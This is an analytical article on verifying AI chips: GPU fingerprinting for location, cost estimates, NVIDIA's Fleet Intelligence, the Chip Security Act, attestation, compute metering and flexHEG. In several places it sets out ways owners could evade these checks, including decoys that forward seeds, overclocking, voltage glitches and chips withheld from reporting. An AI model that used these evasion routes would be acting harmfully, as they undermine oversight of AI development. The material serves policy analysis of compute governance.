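In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) propose instead to identify the chip by the small physical differences that manufacturing leaves between GPUs of the same model. In their test program, the GPU's many processors race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it varies between GPUs. A number called a seed changes the conditions of the race. Before a chip is sold, the verifier would record the chip's results for many secret seeds. Later, the verifier would send one of those seeds, time the reply and compare the result with the record. Each seed could be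 used only once, because the owner could store the answer and reuse it.

Tee and Happel rented 24 NVIDIA H200s, the H100's successor within the same generation, and ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, 480 runs in total. They used eight of each ten runs as the record and tried to match the other two against it. They matched a single run to the right GPU 98.8% of the time. When they took the better match from a pair of runs, this rose to 100% (95% confidence interval: 98.5 to 100%).

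The test was easier than a real inspection. The program picked the closest match among 24 GPUs that were all already on record, and nobody was trying to cheat. A real verifier would also have to reject an unknown GPU or a simulation of the right one. Tee and Happel say they have not yet established whether fingerprints stay the same after transport, at different temperatures or over a GPU's lifetime.

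Recording enough seeds would take time as well. Checking a chip once a day for five years would use about 1,825 seeds. With eight recorded runs per seed, at 2.9 seconds each, the maker would have to run the program on each chip for nearly 12 hours before selling it.

The length of each run is a bigger problem for location. Tee and Happel do not report how much the 2.9 seconds vary, but suppose the variation is 1%:

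```
2.9 s × 1%       = 29 ms
29 ms × 100 km   = 2,900 km
```

The method is currently promising for checking a GPU's identity but poor for measuring its distance. An owner who made the program run 1% faster, perhaps by raising the GPU's clock speed, would gain the same 2,900 km, assuming signals travel at fibre speed. The fingerprint could still expose a decoy that had a copied key but no access to the real GPU. It would be less effective against a decoy that forwarded the seed to the real GPU 2,000 km away and passed back the answer.

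### Costs, and who should run the servers

In 2024, IAPS judged that chip designers could soon add timing checks through software alone, probably for less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer later attributed a much larger estimate to IAPS, of 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. At that price, $1 million would pay for ten servers for four years, so the lower estimate only makes sense for a small network or one that rents much cheaper servers.

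*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), was more cautious. It called the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and argued that the method's serious shortcomings had received too little attention. CSET expects location checks to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, and it recommends following up the leads with physical inspections. IAPS had also presented timing as a way to direct investigators, so the two disagree more about how cheap and dependable the checks would be than about their purpose.

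CSET compared methods of locating chips on accuracy, security, repeatability and whether outsiders could verify the result. Only pings and physical inspections met all four tests. Video inspections, inventory software and GPS were among the methods that failed on security. CSET also simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the study, told Tavenner that inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. This is good evidence that pings are better value than inspections, at least under CSET's assumptions, but it doesn't show how many chips either method would find in practice.

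CSET recommends that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, let companies try different methods before it decides whether to require one. A single body should be responsible for knowing where each chip belongs, even after several resales. CSET proposes that an independent organisation, certified by BIS, run the landmarks and the servers that collect the results. A chip maker that ran them itself would have a conflict of interest, because it could lose a customer over a bad result. An independent operator would still rely on NVIDIA's certificates to know which GPU had replied.

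### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA already has software that reports location. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool for customers to monitor their GPUs. According to a Reuters report relayed by The Decoder, NVIDIA's location software uses the GPU's confidential-computing functions and measures the delay in communicating with NVIDIA's servers, so it probably combines attestation with network timing. Its accuracy is reportedly similar to that of other internet-based location services, so it can probably identify a country but not a building.

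On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, which had been optional for everyone. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and customers can use it to show BIS auditors the identity and location of their chips. The announcement does not explain how the tool measures location or what happens if a customer fails a check. If the timing servers still belong to NVIDIA, the arrangement has the conflict of interest that CSET wants to avoid. The requirement also reaches only customers who deal openly with NVIDIA, because a smuggler's shell company has no reason to install the tool.

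### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some form of location check. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a matching bill in the House. The original version covered high-performance chips in export-control categories 3A090 and 4A090, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. It would also have required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

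The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. It gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered exports, according to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The 2025 version allowed 180 days. The mechanism must, as far as practicable, allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted a chip.

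Under the bill, Commerce could accept site inspections or company attestations instead of ping-based checks, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). "Attestation" here means a statement by a company, which is much weaker evidence than a chip's signed reply. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, also objects that the bill's "periodic" inspections need not be random. An owner who knows the date could bring missing chips back for the inspection.

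Supporters have tried to pass the measure through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed their own version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). In November, Newsroom America listed the Chip Security Act as one of three chip bills that might go into the NDAA.

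Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott first backed the chip measures on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported the next day that his was the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach three export-control bills to the defense bill. Negotiators expected to release the combined text within days. The Chip Security Act was therefore close to passage in early December but not yet law, and its final wording could still differ from the committee's.

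### The dispute over backdoors

Supporters describe the Chip Security Act as a modest requirement that uses functions the chips already have. *The Chip Security Act*, by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that campaigns for the bill, quotes a clause saying the bill cannot be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing (disabling a chip outside a permitted area). Companies would prove where their chips are, and sites without an internet connection could use audits instead.

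The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents NVIDIA and other chip companies, opposes the bill. In July 2025 it and other trade groups called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a technical review first. In March 2026 the association called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The claim that they are untested has some force, because little is public about the H100 demonstration. Infeasibility is harder to argue now that NVIDIA offers its own location tool. Some critics also object that major chip design changes take two or three years, but the signing key is already in the hardware, and IAPS has estimated that a software version could be ready in as little as six months.

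Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said the company could do it. He described their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this." Nothing was in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to a request for confirmation. Newsroom America's summary of the interview also referred to Jensen Huang's resignation as NVIDIA's chief executive, although NVIDIA still listed him as chief executive on 30 November. Foster's account is consistent with what Fleet Intelligence can do, but it is weak evidence by itself.

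NVIDIA's main public objection concerns trust. It fears that overseas customers will buy elsewhere if they think Washington can watch or disable their GPUs. After the tracking proposals appeared, Chinese authorities questioned the security of NVIDIA's chips, and the company replied that they contained no backdoors or kill switches and should not have any. In July 2026, Beijing denounced the plan to add three chip measures to the NDAA as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

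The supporters are right that a timed, signed reply exposes none of the customer's data and gives nobody the power to stop the chip. But customers cannot easily confirm that a GPU does nothing else, because NVIDIA keeps most of its firmware closed. The worry about later demands is also reasonable. IAPS discussed disabling or slowing chips that fail a location check, and the unsigned proposal suggests the same once the system has proved accurate. Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 under which an advanced GPU would need a licence to operate, verified before the chip could connect.

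## Can attestation show how a chip is used?

A regulator might want evidence that a GPU is running approved firmware, that a particular program ran on it, and that a developer's total computation stayed within a limit. An H100's attestation report supports only the first of these claims. The report would look the same whether the GPU was training a model, answering chatbot users or sitting idle.

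The verifier's result adds no information about the work a chip does. Intel's documentation for its attestation service (2026) includes a sample result for two Blackwell GPUs, which covers their firmware and settings but not which programs they ran or how much work they did.

Laws use total computation as a rough measure of what a model can do. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found that rules in the EU, the US and the UK all relied on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical check.

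### Linking a program to a GPU

The GPU does not measure the customer's software, so evidence about a program has to come from the CPU. Joint attestation combines the two:

1. When the confidential virtual machine starts, the CPU hashes the software loaded into it. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version, the CPU then signs a report containing this measurement and any data the virtual machine wants to add.
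2. Software inside the virtual machine then requests the GPU's own report, as *EnclaveX* (2026) describes.
3. A verifier checks both reports. Intel's service can cover up to eight GPUs in one request and returns a single token with the CPU and GPU results.
4. The verifier confirms that the measured software is a version that checks its GPU before starting work.

Without the last check, the two reports could be genuine but unrelated. Intel's software can collect evidence from a GPU on a different server, so a combined token does not by itself show that the measured program used that GPU.

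*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a working system that links a GPU's attestation to the software using it. The virtual machine's attestation covers hashes of the permitted programs, their start-up commands and the files they can reach. One of those programs is vLLM, which runs language models for users and starts only after the GPU passes attestation in production mode. Users check that the virtual machine contains software that examines the GPU's evidence, rather than examining that evidence themselves.

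Anyone relying on a combined token also has to read all of it. In Intel's sample, both GPUs pass, but the token marks the CPU's security status as "OutOfDate" and lists six security advisories. A regulator who looked only at the overall GPU result would miss this.

An owner with physical access can attack the CPU too. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) cites TEE.fail, a low-cost 2025 attack on CPU protections through the memory bus. An owner who could forge the CPU's report could claim to be running any program.

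### Activity after launch

A launch measurement covers what the virtual machine contained when it started. If it contained a standard training environment that accepts any script, the measurement would be the same for an hour of fine-tuning as for three months of training a new model. Showing how a chip is used is harder in large data centres because they often use Kubernetes, which starts programs and moves them between machines as demand changes. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026) argues that existing attestation systems have not fully solved this problem.

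One remedy is to keep signing after launch. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes an approach under development at the companies EQTY Lab and Mithril Security. Keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the starting software and a temporary session key. The session key then signs any code or data loaded later. An auditor with the full logs can check them against the signatures. The developer would find it hard to falsify a log, but could still run other work without logging it.

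A hash also reveals little about a secret program. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes running two jobs in protected environments. One builds the program and ties its measurement to a hash of the source code. The other runs automated tests on the same source code and signs the results. An outsider could then learn that the program passed those tests without seeing the code. They still couldn't learn how long the program ran or on how many GPUs.

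### Counting and limiting computation

Supporting a claim about total computation would require each chip to have a meter that its owner cannot alter. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests counting something simple, such as clock cycles, in a protected part of the chip and signing the count with the chip's own key.

The H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory traffic and power, but NVIDIA designed them for debugging. According to Monfared and colleagues, someone who controls the host can reset, forge or suppress them. Confidential mode also turns them off in its production setting. New firmware would therefore have to read the counters inside the GPU, keep a total across resets and release only that total. SPDM could carry this total in one of the measurement blocks it lets the manufacturer define.

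A total for each chip still does not show what the chips did together. A developer might report that 80% of a data centre was serving users when all of it was training one model. O'Gara and colleagues therefore propose checks on cluster configuration, meaning which chips exchange data at high speed. The chips could encrypt their connections and share keys only with other approved chips, up to a limit set by a regulator.

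A few compromised devices could defeat such a limit by passing training updates between two supposedly separate clusters. Some training methods also need little communication. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. One such project, INTELLECT-1, synchronised its machines only once every 38 minutes.

Unlike usage reports, which describe past work, a licence can limit future work. In offline licensing, a regulator signs a licence for a set amount of computation, and the chip slows down or stops when it has used that amount. The licence names one chip, so the owner cannot use it on another. Each licence also has a serial number, and the chip prevents reuse by rejecting any number lower than the last one it accepted. In a design from the research organisation RAND, a chip without a valid licence falls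 to 1% of its normal performance.

Petrie and Aarne think new firmware signed by the manufacturer could add licensing to existing chips. A regulator could then renew a licence only after receiving satisfactory usage reports. The owner might get round the firmware with a voltage glitch, which briefly disturbs the power supply as the chip checks the firmware's signature. On a chip without protection against this, the check can wrongly pass.

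### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most ambitious proposal, flexHEG, adds a separate device to monitor the AI chip. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues introduced it in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024). A "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and everything else, where it can inspect data and instructions going in and out. A secure enclosure protects the chip and the guarantee processor from tampering. Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest replacing the server's network card with one that contains the guarantee processor, because data passing between servers already goes through the network card.

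They also work out how to count operations across many chips. If each chip passed on only a running total, the count would be wrong whenever data returned to a chip it had already visited:

Chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B. Chip B does 1,000 more and sends its result back to A.

Running total:      A adds B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 = 5,000 (wrong)
Separate entries:   A 2,000 + B 1,000                 = 3,000
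```

Each guarantee processor therefore keeps a separate entry for every chip and updates an entry only when it receives a higher number for that chip. The log for a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes.

A developer might try to hide earlier work by loading a half-trained model as if it were ordinary data. The guarantee processor could require an auditor's approval for outside data or hold the data back for months. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month delay between runs, a developer would need more than two years to reach 10^27.

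The proposals differ in how much they need beyond today's chips:

| Proposal | What it needs | Form of proof in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Signed workload logs (Petrie and Aarne) | Existing CPU and GPU attestation, plus new software | Attestation in general |
| Signed usage reports (O'Gara and colleagues) | Protected meters, in new firmware or hardware | Attestation and signatures in general |
| Cluster checks (O'Gara and colleagues) | New firmware, and encryption hardware on chips that lack it | Chip identities and a root of trust |
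| Offline licences (O'Gara and colleagues) | New firmware, or new hardware for stronger protection | Signed licences |
| FlexHEG (Petrie and Aarne) | New hardware, or adapted network cards | Signed certificates in general |

None of these descriptions specifies SPDM. Petrie and Aarne estimate that flexHEG could be ready in two to four years if it proves easy to fit to existing systems. They expect that if manufacturers had to build it into new chips, it would be 3.7 to 7.9 years before those chips replaced older ones in frontier AI development. Ansari rates on-chip meters, flexHEG and hardware-enforced licences as still needing research and development.

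### The chips that never report

Even perfect meters would leave a gap. Suppose a developer has 30,000 H100s, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second, and achieves 40% of that in practice:

```
Combined rate:     30,000 × 10^15 × 0.4           = 1.2 × 10^19 per second
Time for 10^26:    10^26 / (1.2 × 10^19)          = 8.3 million s ≈ 96.5 days
Work by 3,000:     3,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.3 million ≈ 10^25 operations
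```

If 3,000 of the chips never report, the regulator receives 27,000 genuine reports that add up to 9 × 10^25 operations. Every certificate, nonce and signature is valid, and the developer appears to stay under a limit of 10^26. The missing 10^25 operations would be enough to train a model at the EU's threshold.

Each attestation report covers only the chip that signed it, so better signatures would not reveal chips that send no report. Cluster checks could reveal those chips if the chips exchanged data with the reporting ones, but not if they ran a separate job.

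As with location checks, a chip registry would show the regulator that 3,000 reports were missing but not why, so an inspector would have to visit. If 10% of the site's GPUs had never reported and the inspector picked 30 GPUs at random, the chance of picking none of that 10% would be about 4% (0.9^30). This works only if the developer has not moved the chips that never reported elsewhere. Smuggled chips might not be in the registry at all.

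Electricity use is another clue, since 3,000 H100s at about 700 watts each draw 2.1 megawatts before cooling. But Ansari points out that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, and that nobody has published false-alarm rates for detecting training this way. He rates inspections as possible today and registries as achievable in the near term.

### Tests that need no trusted firmware

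Some researchers have tried to learn how a GPU is used without trusting its keys or firmware. In *SAGE*, Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022) used software alone to verify code running on an A100, an older NVIDIA GPU without the H100's confidential mode. They argued that such a method would still work if an attacker extracted secrets from the hardware.

Monfared and colleagues instead tested whether a GPU was busy. They gave it tasks and timed the answers, expecting other work on the same GPU to cause delays. They used four kinds of task:

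- Hash puzzles, which the GPU solves by trying many inputs at once.
- Long chains of calculations in which each step needs the previous result.
- Multiplications of large matrices, which use the same circuits as most AI work.
- A memory test, which checks whether a large block of random data is still in the GPU's own memory.

The verifier can check the matrix task without repeating the multiplication. To test whether A × B = C, it picks a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr. In exact arithmetic, a wrong answer has at most a 1 in 2 chance of passing one round, and at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five. For the 32,768-by-32,768 matrices in the experiment, five rounds take about 1/2,000 as much computation as the multiplication.

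The researchers ran the hash puzzles and chained calculations on a T4, a small data-centre GPU, and the matrix and memory tests on an H100. Running language models at the same time slowed the answers in each of the first three tests. Solving a hash puzzle depends on luck, so the times varied widely and the verifier would need many samples. Times for the chained calculations were much steadier.

The memory test gave the clearest result. The researchers put 60 gigabytes of random data in the H100's memory, then asked for a calculation that needed it. If the data had moved to the server's ordinary memory, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer. Running a 72-billion-parameter model pushed some of the data out and visibly delayed the answer.

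The memory test barely affected power use or the speed of a permitted model, because it ran only at random moments up to two minutes apart. But its data filled three-quarters of the memory on an 80-gigabyte H100. That might be acceptable for a GPU that is supposed to be idle or doing only small jobs, but not for one that needs its full memory. The other tests took less memory but ran continuously, which raised power use and slowed the permitted work.

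Monfared and colleagues set no threshold for passing and measured no rates of false alarms or missed cases. They describe the results as indicators, not proof. Their hardware test identifies only the model of GPU, not the individual chip, so an owner could pass with a spare H100 while another H100 trained an AI system. The tests might help check a claim that a known GPU is idle, but they cannot identify a program or count its operations.

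### Privacy, control and distrust between states

Detailed usage reports could reveal trade secrets, such as how much computation a company spends on a new model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the guarantee processor check the details locally and release only a statement such as "this model was trained with less than X operations". The 2024 design also lets the owner review anything that leaves the device. This approach protects privacy well for simple limits but less well for complicated rules, because a developer wrongly accused of breaking one might have to reveal its work to show that it complied.

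Licences raise a harder problem, because whoever issues them can cut off a customer or a whole country. FlexHEG would require several parties to approve any change to the rules. If all of them had to agree, one state could block an urgent security fix, but if only a few had to, they could impose rules on everyone else. The designers also suggest letting owners return to a basic set of rules at any time, but then nobody could force them to fix a security flaw in it. A system that only reports use avoids much of this danger, because updates can remain voluntary and nobody needs the power to stop a chip.

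States that distrust each other would also have to trust the device. China, for example, has little reason to accept evidence that depends on an American company's keys and secret firmware. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the guarantee processor's design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Another option is to use three processors from different manufacturers and accept the result that at least two of them produce. Open designs would make a backdoor harder to include, but every party would still need access to the factories or to samples of the finished chips.

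No enclosure is likely to keep out a determined government. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best ones available today, although the cost per device is unknown. They and Ansari therefore argue that verification needs tamper evidence, meaning that an attack leaves marks an inspector can find. Ansari compares this with how the International Atomic Energy Agency relies on seals, cameras and visits to detect cheating. A state might open a few chips unnoticed, but opening thousands without leaving a trace would be much harder. A backdoor added at the factory would be more dangerous, because it could affect a whole production run and leave every seal intact.

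Tamper evidence is a realistic standard for usage reports, but it is not enough for licences. If an owner is willing to break the seals openly, the enclosure must disable the chip before the owner can remove the controls. Even for reports, tamper evidence works only if inspectors have regular access to the chip. An inspector who found a broken seal would have to discard every report the chip had signed since the previous visit.
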